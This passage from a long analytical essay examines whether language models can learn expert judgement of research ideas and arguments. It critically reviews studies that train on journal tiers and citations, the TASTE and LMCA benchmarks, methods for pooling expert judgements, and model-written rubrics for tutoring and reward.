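Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make more similar moves, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But the models were also small and were given only the written moves, not the board, so they may have been unable to play much above 1500 whatever data they were trained on.

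The chess models removed errors from human play, and the researchers say the results are no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts. The chess program AlphaZero did become far stronger than any human, but it learned by playing against itself and seeing which games it won. Research ideas have no such quick and clear result, so two groups of researchers have instead used records of what happened to published papers.

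### Learning from where papers appeared

The journal a paper appears in reflects the decisions of several reviewers and editors, and a field produces thousands of these decisions. Gong and colleagues tested whether language models could learn from this record. The 48 management editors and board members in their study hardly agreed with one another.

The researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model summarised articles from these journals as short research pitches, leaving out the findings and the names of the authors and journals. The researchers then fine-tuned several fairly small models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches in each field, with the journal's tier as the label. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

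| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The training was cheap, at about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a specialised chip for all eight fields. In management, the researchers also compared the models with people on 120 pitches:

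| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models from March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches on which the vote was tied, so the experts' figure covers only 89 of the 120.

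The fine-tuned models were also more accurate when they were more confident. In the tenth of predictions where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged about 95% across the eight fields. The human experts were no more accurate when they felt confident. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain cases, rather than to replace peer review.

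### Did the models and the experts have the same task?

This is strong evidence that models can learn to predict journal tiers, but much weaker evidence that they judge research better than editors do. Where a paper is published also depends on how well the study was done, so a good idea may end up in a minor journal and a modest one in a top journal. An expert who correctly saw the promise of an idea that ended up in a minor journal would be counted as wrong here. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journal tier is only a proxy for quality.

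The researchers also asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea from "Top" to "Fair" without showing them labelled examples, while the management models had learned from 4,479 pitches labelled with the journal's tier. The experts agreed moderately on which ideas were better, but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. Showing them a few hundred labelled examples first would have made the comparison fairer.

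Another test suggests that the boundaries between tiers matter a great deal. In this test, which no people took, models had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Its lead over those two models was therefore about 8 and 6 percentage points, whereas the best fine-tuned model had beaten the average leading model by about 28 points on the four-tier test. The models without fine-tuning could already judge fairly well which ideas would do better, but they couldn't tell where one tier ended and the next began. One of them put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Naming lists of journals in the instructions helped only modestly, so the models may have needed examples to find the boundaries.

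The junior researchers' votes also suggest that they were judging something other than journal tier, or that they shared many of their mistakes. With about three votes per pitch, as in the expert groups, the juniors' majority vote was right 36% of the time. With 21 votes per pitch, it was right only 41% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong tiers, 21 votes should have raised accuracy to a little over 50%.

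It is also unclear what the fine-tuned models learned. Gong and colleagues argue that it can't have been superficial clues, because the same models were close to chance before training. This doesn't follow, since training may have taught them which clues go with which tier. The sociology journals included some on tourism and hospitality, and the bottom tier in each field could include journals that belonged mainly to another field. A model could learn to put tourism in the bottom tier without judging whether an idea was good. The researchers left such journals out only in additional checks. They also say the pitches omit methods, but one of their sample pitches mentions an experiment with four conditions and another mentions a survey in three waves.

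Two further results suggest that much of the learning was narrow. Models trained on management were right only 32% to 38% of the time on average in the other seven fields. When the researchers shortened the management pitches to a few sentences, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something that didn't depend on the full wording.

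In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues trained models to reason in words before naming a tier, and rewarded them for correct answers. These models reached only 40.3%. The researchers think the score is low because the judgement is tacit and hard to break into steps. That may be right, but another group trained models in much the same way and got good results.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journals. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned in words about which would have more citations, and got a reward if it chose correctly.

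Training raised the best model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on a test of 1,000 pairs of papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, a difference of about 11 pairs, which could easily be chance. The test showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored only about 5% before training, so part of its improvement came from learning to give the same answer in either order.

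The training carried over to other measures of success. The best model's accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. Its accuracy on citations to papers published after the training period rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gains remained when both papers were linked to the same academic, so the model had learned more than which authors or universities attract citations.

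These results partly answer the objection that citations only measure popularity, because review scores come from people who have read the paper. But reviewers and citing authors may be drawn to the same fashionable topics. Gong and colleagues add that citations build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige, so they are a poor record of what a reviewer could have known at the time. Tong and colleagues accept that important papers may attract few citations at first.

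The main results include no comparison with people, so they can't show that the model judges papers better than scientists do. The researchers also used a trained judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. About 80% of the time, three other language models preferred its ideas to those it proposed before this training, but nobody carried out the research to see whether the ideas were good.

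### Mistakes that everyone shares

These methods all work by removing variation, so they cannot correct a mistake that most judges make. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", a formula fitted to their judgements will repeat them.

As with majority votes, removing variation can make such a mistake more frequent. Suppose that 60% of chess players fall for the same trap and 40% find the right reply (again, the numbers are invented). A model that imitates them will fall for the trap 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time near a temperature of 0.

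The same could happen with research. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit reviewers' known tendency to favour modest extensions of existing work over new ideas. Because reviewers are inconsistent, an unusual paper rejected at one journal may be accepted at another. A model that had learned the reviewers' usual preference would reject it at both.

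## How well do models match experts when there is no answer key?

Researchers test models on fuzzy tasks, such as judging untested research proposals or objections to moral theories, by comparing the models' judgements with those of experts. They do this because these tasks have no record to check a judge against, like a psychiatric diagnosis, journal tier or citation count, and other people's opinions are the only available comparison.

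### How TASTE collected its labels

The TASTE test began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month AI safety fellowship. Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to these proposals, and then write new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of selection, they had 45 questions with three proposals each, or 135 in total.

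The ten researchers who judged these proposals had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them took each question, in three steps:

1. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question.
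3. Each researcher revised their own scores. The partners did not have to agree.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences. This is a better test than agreement between partners, because partners might have persuaded each other.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
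|---|---|---|
| All, same question | 53% (370 comparisons) | 49% (353) |
| Strong confidence, same question | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points, same question | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points, different questions | 59% (270) | 79% (135) |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and strong confidence alone raised it only to 59%. Agreement reached 68% only with both, and with so few comparisons, the difference between 59% and 68% could easily be chance. The larger gains in the last two rows make a real effect more likely, although the comparisons between different questions reuse the same scores many times.

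Discussion may have shown researchers when to be confident without improving their preferences much, which would explain why agreement rose only among the judgements they felt strongly about. Pooling two opinions does not seem to explain the rise, since averaging the partners' solo scores gave 57%. But in a breakdown by person, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six who were ever strongly confident after discussion improved by 5 to 40 points, but each made eight or fewer of these comparisons.

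### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
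| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from a misreading, a confusing passage or a gap in someone's reading, which a conversation can often clear up. A 12-minute conversation will not settle whether a technique generalises, though an experiment might. When two people weigh novelty differently, it may be that neither is mistaken.

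These categories depend on what the researchers said about their own judgements, so some of the differences in weighting may come from experience that the researchers could not put into words.

### What the filters left out

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

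Researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs of proposals, no outsider had read both, so this figure mostly compares one outsider's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Baig and colleagues report in a summary that agreement was 83% among outsiders who had scored both proposals, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Had they chosen at random which pairs to drop to meet the limit on appearances, the 77% figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%.

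The filters removed 85 of the 135 proposals and all the close calls, so TASTE doesn't cover the kind of choice a funder makes between two good proposals. It also provides little evidence about outstanding ideas, because the researchers gave a 5 in only 20 of their 1,071 scores. The labels mostly reflect the taste of two people, who supplied 65 of the 92, while four of the ten researchers supplied none.

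Without filters, though, there would have been little to test. In a separate round with no discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred model-written proposals to human-written ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of proposal were equally good. Starting with the cases on which experts are clearest is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of research judgement in general. Even in this set, most of the outside scores pointed the other way on 16 of the 92 pairs.

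### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Some otherwise stronger models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. The lowest score was 41%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If 19 models all guessed at random, the highest score would average about 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence by itself. The model's improvement from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer is more persuasive, as is its 69% score on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

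The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, the human figure falls to 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 8.

The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the rubric excluded in favour of the quality of the idea. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well each answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, though on only 18 pairs.

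Many models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability Qwen3.7-Max gave by an average of 25 points, compared with 4 points for Fable 5. Much of Qwen's apparent position bias was occasion noise, since asking it the same question again in the same order changed its answer by 16 points. Models that changed their answers more tended to score worse, even though the scores average over both orders.

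The next table shows what happened when models received the researchers' rubric, examples of their earlier judgements, or both.

| Model | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

Models often picked up simple rules from the examples, such as that one researcher marks down ideas that depend on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues call these rules flawed heuristics, because they are not what anyone means by good research taste. But the main version of the test asks the model to predict what a particular researcher thought, and learning that person's dislikes is a sensible way to do so. When the instructions asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%. So 60% is not a firm upper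 limit, although picking the best of many set-ups after seeing the results will exaggerate what the models can do.

The models' judgements of novelty also seem to contain useful information that their preferences don't reflect. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no correlation with the models' own preferences. The models mostly preferred whichever proposal they judged more important, and these judgements had little to do with the researchers' choices. Similarly, the doctors in Dawes's example recorded the right features of a biopsy but combined them badly.

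Comparing these scores with the human 77% may be unfair to the models, because the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them had all discussed the proposals, while the models had not. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers with a two-point gap agreed only 59% of the time on proposals that answered different questions. That is close to Fable 5's overall score, though on a different set of pairs.

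It would be fairer to say that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals. A reasoning model may be able to argue both sides by itself, but it has no partner to point out what it misread. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5 but did not reliably help the other models. A more equal comparison would let several models discuss the proposals and revise their scores.

### Newer models on related tests

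The newest model in these tests came out in July 2026. Later models do very well at some parts of research judgement, at least where an experiment can settle who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments by having them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

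Choosing what to study may be harder for models than designing the study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than Snyder but mostly failed to pick better questions. According to a Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model reached 50% on the choice of question. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on the choice of question.

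By contrast, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *IdeaTaste* that models' proposals matched human research in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approach. But they compared the proposals with papers published the following year, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against the model.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

It is hard to grade an answer to a question like "Is utilitarianism the right moral theory?", because philosophers have no accepted way to settle it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had experts rate objections to a position instead of the position itself. Their dataset, LMCA, covers subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI risk. They give roughly this case for rating arguments:

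1. Few large philosophical debates have ever ended, but people on both sides often accept that the same arguments are important.
2. An argument is easier to judge in context. The objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of value is sensible against an unrestricted version of the theory, but almost irrelevant if its defender has limited it to finite cases.
3. It is sometimes easier to judge one quality of an argument, such as how central its target is, than to judge the whole.
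4. People reach conclusions by considering arguments, so better judgements of arguments should help them reach better conclusions.

The last step is the least secure because two people could rate every argument the same and still reach opposite conclusions if they combine the arguments differently. The TASTE researchers similarly differed in how they weighed novelty and importance.

The rubric has seven parts, each with a score from 0 to 1:

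| Part | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
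| Overall | How good the objection is as a whole |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. For example, an objection that completely refutes a claim (strength 1) carrying a quarter of the position's weight (centrality 0.25) refutes a quarter of the position. Raters often can't tell whether an objection is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

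One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another objection, that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9.

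In a case like this, a rater can state the reason for the score, and someone else can check it without deciding whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". Other ratings depend more on tacit judgement. Cooper and colleagues found that there was sometimes no concrete reason for a difference of less than 0.3 between two strength ratings in the middle of the scale.

How strong some objections seem also depends on whether the rater shares an intuition. One objection is that if one person was born without legs and another had their legs removed at birth by the government, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters scored its strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. Cooper and colleagues accept that people's intuitions about such examples often match the conclusions they already hold.

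### How consistent were the LMCA ratings?

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 LMCA had 2,140 ratings of 1,461 objections to 560 positions. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the objections. The other raters supplied about 700 ratings, so more than half of the objections must have only one rating. LMCA therefore largely measures how well a model agrees with one expert.

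To check how reliable that expert's ratings were, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate about 50 objections. Most of the raters knew that this set would be used to check agreement, but Cooper did not. The raters then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The table shows how far different ratings were from the group's final average, where 0 means identical ratings. The overall score accounts for half of this distance, and the other parts of the rubric account for the rest.

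| Ratings | Distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after rechecking them | 0.077 |
| Raters' final ratings, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing other people's, and this brought her much closer to the final average. Her ratings must have changed by at least about 0.05 on average, and possibly by much more. She could see the best models' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the average includes her own final ratings.

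Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail an objection needs. After discussion, nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained large, including the one about legs and freedom. Raters came to agree about the strength of one objection while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which supports the decision to rate arguments.

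Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling on agreement is about 85. Correlation doesn't measure how harsh the ratings are, so a model that gave half of every expert rating would score as well as one that matched the experts exactly.

The best published result from August 2026 is Claude Opus 5's score of 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. This score is easy to misread because LMCA counts for only 60% of the index. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent and a test of decision theory with right answers. LMCA's estimated ceiling is 85, which puts the ceiling for the index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Even with full marks on the other two tests, Opus 5 needed at least 56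 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores were still well below 85, but they expected models to start approaching that ceiling in about a year.

Reaching 85 would be good evidence that a model can rate arguments as these experts do. It would be weaker evidence that the model can rate them as philosophers in general would, because the ceiling comes from a small group of colleagues who used the same rubric and discussed it at length.

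### Four ways to bring judges together

The procedures behind TASTE and LMCA resemble older ones. All of them start with private judgements, but they differ in how the judges learn what others think and in who makes the final judgement.

| Method | How judges learn what others think | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries over several rounds | Each expert answers again in private, and an organiser combines the answers |
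| IDEA protocol | Anonymous estimates, followed by open discussion | Each expert estimates again in private, and an organiser averages the estimates |
| Small-group debate | Conversation in groups of about five | Each group agrees on one answer, and an organiser averages across groups |
| Medical adjudication | Discussion of the cases on which specialists differ | The specialists agree on one label |

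The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In a study published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts talk to share evidence and check whether they understand the question the same way, but it does not ask them to agree. Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar. The main difference is that TASTE keeps one researcher's revised preference as the label, while IDEA would average several.

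In 2018, Joaquín Navajas and colleagues tested small-group debate with a live crowd of 5,180 people, using general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers, so the groups must have done more than average their members' errors. But the questions had right answers, and somebody in each group may have known a useful fact.

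Jonathan Krause and colleagues (2018) had three retinal specialists discuss photographs of diabetic patients' eyes until they agreed on a grade. When this grade differed from the earlier majority vote, the most common reason was that doctors had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Voting can't correct this if two of the three doctors miss them, but in a discussion the third can point them out on the photograph.

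### Does discussion correct errors or produce conformity?

Judges who agree more after talking may have corrected their mistakes, or they may have deferred to whoever was most senior or confident. Anonymity in the Delphi method protects against deference to a particular person, but less against deference to the group, because experts who see the group's typical answer may move towards it without learning anything new.

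In the eye study, discussion clearly corrected errors, since the doctors could all look at the missed detail. In LMCA, Cooper's rechecking also seems to have corrected errors, since she moved towards the group's eventual view before she knew what the others thought. The later discussion is harder to interpret because the raters were told not to defer but may have done so without noticing.

TASTE tests this more directly. If partners only conform to each other, discussion should not increase their agreement with the other pair, and for most judgements it did not. When researchers had weak or medium confidence, this agreement fell from about 52% before discussion to 44% afterwards. The fall below 50% is probably chance, because nothing in the procedure would push the two pairs towards opposite views. But these figures are no evidence that discussion corrected errors in the less confident judgements.

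Strongly confident researchers agreed more with the other pair after discussion, which conformity between partners can't easily explain. Discussion may have corrected misreadings, or both pairs may have found the same arguments persuasive. An objection such as "somebody has already done this" is easier to put into words than a feeling that an unpromising idea could lead somewhere. If discussion favours what people can explain, it may increase agreement by removing tacit judgement as well as mistakes.

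A developer who collects labels this way should therefore keep the original ones, as Cooper and colleagues do. The developer could then check which changes corrected a specific error, such as a misread sentence, and which had no stated reason.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A developer can model each judge separately instead of bringing judges together. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher chose between two proposals 25 times. The system learned from 15 of those choices and was tested on the other ten.

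A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. The system then predicts a researcher's choice between A and B from

preference for A = sum of (weight × A's lead on each criterion) + adjustments for special cases

The criterion scores are the same for everybody, but the weights and adjustments can differ. In an invented example, A is one point more novel than B, and B is one point more general than A. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 prefers A, because its weighted total is one point higher. With the weights reversed, B's total is one point higher, so a researcher using those weights prefers B.

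Fifteen choices are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts with weights for a typical researcher and adjusts them. Fan and colleagues obtained the starting weights from the preferences of several language models, which were given information about what later happened to each line of research. The finished system doesn't get this information.

| Method | Score on the seven researchers' choices |
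|---|---|
| A language model with the 15 choices in its instructions | 0.479 |
| The typical-researcher model, with no personal adjustment | 0.680 |
| The same, with personal weights | 0.679 |
| The same, with personal weights and adjustments for special cases | 0.693 |

The score gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about, and counts a prediction as correct only if it is correct with the proposals in both orders. Fan and colleagues' formula always gives the same answer in both orders, because swapping the proposals only reverses the sign of the result. A language model that changes its answer when the order changes gets no credit for that pair, so part of the gap between 0.479 and 0.693 may reflect order effects rather than worse prediction of the researcher's taste.

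Almost all of the system's success came from predicting what a typical researcher would choose. Adjusting for the individual raised the score by 0.013, or about one of the 70 choices in the test. With a smaller language model the gain was larger, from 0.538 to 0.613, but the score rose and fell as the system received more choices. Fan and colleagues also describe two researchers who made opposite choices between the same proposals, and the full system predicted more of these choices than personal weights alone did. The opposite choices show why a single set of weights can't fit everyone, but two people are not much evidence that 15 choices are enough to tell researchers apart.

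In a further test, 20 researchers from several fields used the system to explore proposals. Excluding ties, they engaged more with the system's choice than with an ordinary language model's in 68% of cases. Both rankings could draw on the researcher's earlier choices. The comparison did not include the typical-researcher model, so the system's advantage may have little to do with personal taste.

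## Can tacit judgement be put into words after all?

A model can learn from experts' verdicts without anyone stating the reasons for them, but people can check, correct and teach from reasons that are written down. Knowledge engineers in the 1970s had to get those reasons by interviewing busy experts. Interview methods have since improved, and some researchers now have language models write the reasons instead.

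### Asking experts about cases

In a think-aloud protocol, an expert works on a real case and says whatever comes to mind while being recorded. This captures thoughts that the expert would forget or tidy up in a later interview. It misses anything the expert does without thinking. Talking may also disturb the work, just as Polanyi's pianist falters when he pays attention to his fingers.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for breaking a task down into its decisions. Interviewers usually ask what the expert noticed in a particular case, what else they considered, and what would have changed their mind. The psychologist Gary Klein, who helped develop these methods, describes in *Sources of Power* (1998) a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. The commander attributed his decision to a sixth sense. By questioning him, Klein found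 that the living room had been hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire would make it, because the main fire was in the basement below. A general question about how to recognise an unsafe building might have got only a textbook answer.

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) describes researchers working in this way with four experienced maths teachers. The researchers showed the teachers real exchanges in which a pupil had made a mistake and asked them to rewrite the tutor's reply. Two of the teachers helped turn their decisions into a procedure, and the other two checked it. The procedure has three steps: identify the kind of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step comes with a list of options, such as "guess" or "careless" for the kind of error.

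This kind of work is hard to do well. The university team that Szymanski and colleagues followed held three 90-minute workshops to improve the written criteria a model used to score the team's chatbot. Some experts kept losing track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They noticed where the model's scores differed from their own, but they couldn't change a criterion and see the new scores immediately, so they made only minor edits. Experts also said the short typed replies they had supplied as training data left out their deeper reasoning.

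### Having a model write down the steps

Cho and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require experts to explain themselves. They took 320 exchanges from the maths tutoring data, each with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's better reply. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to work out from these the decisions that experts make before replying. One version of the instructions specified three steps, to match the teachers' own procedure, and another didn't set a number. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote steps without seeing any exchanges.

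In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 new mistakes. Cho and colleagues averaged the replies' scores for usefulness, caring and sounding human, each from 0 to 10. In the second study, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one set of steps, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. Their replies got scores only for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
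|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps the teachers had stated | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without any exchanges | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, no set number | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The steps in the last row did best in both studies. They beat the teachers' own steps by 0.25 points for the model and 0.52 points for the novices, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The novices who read them scored about the same as the experts, but the margin of error runs from 0.78 points better to 0.61 points worse. Screening for attention and following instructions removed only one person from the group without guidance but between 6 and 15 from each of the other groups, which may make the guidance look slightly more effective than it was.

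GPT-4o did most of the scoring, although it had also written the steps and the replies in the first study. To check the scores, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 replies without knowing where each came from. Their rankings matched GPT-4o's well for caring (a correlation of 0.79) and less well for usefulness (0.54). Scoring with another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results. These checks make the scores more credible, but 40 mixed replies are too few to confirm a difference of a quarter of a point between two sets of steps.

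The scores also imply that the experts' own replies were only 0.04 points better than those GPT-4o wrote with no guidance. Either GPT-4o was already about as good as experienced teachers at this task, or the scoring favours the way language models write. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

### Are these the experts' reasons?

Cho and colleagues' results support the claim that a language model can write advice that raises scores. Their conclusion, that language models can explain experts better than the experts can explain themselves, goes further than these results. It is doubtful that the advice describes how the experts think.

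Compared with the teachers' steps, GPT-4o's steps most clearly improved how caring the replies were, while the differences in usefulness could be due to chance in both studies. In GPT-4o's steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies by novices who read them opened with something like "Good try". The teachers' list also included encouragement, but as one of ten strategies, with no guidance on when to use any of them. So the teachers' steps may have done worse because of how the researchers presented them, rather than because the teachers had knowledge they couldn't state. A fairer comparison would use advice that the teachers had written for beginners.

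GPT-4o may also have already learned most of this. When Cho and colleagues replaced its steps with general tips from a college's tutor-training web page, its replies scored about as well overall, though they were more caring but 0.4 points less useful. With two newer Claude models, the steps written from the experts' replies again worked better than the teachers' steps, but not significantly better than steps written without access to any replies.

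Some of the steps can't have come from the data. The last of the eight is to end the interaction by praising the pupil's progress, but each exchange in the data stops at the expert's first reply. The experts' replies also use few of the steps. For example, when a pupil said that Mike had 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4, the expert praised the attempt and suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

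Cho and colleagues found that the model's steps improved as it read more exchanges, up to a point. They take this as evidence that it learned how the experts decide and did not just copy their style. However, a model that just copied style would probably improve with more examples too.

A better test would be whether the steps predict how an expert responds to a new mistake, and how that response changes when one detail of the case changes. Experts' own explanations need the same test. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. This matters little for training a novice tutor, who only needs good advice, but more to a developer who wants to know how an expert would judge an unusual case.

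### Rubrics as a training signal

Developers can also use written criteria to train a model directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, mostly by breaking a reference answer down into criteria. A second model checked each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version,

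reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on the rubric for this question, with the weights used in training. The first recommends 780 units, and the second recommends 150 without showing any calculation.

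| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
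| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 | 2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55 |

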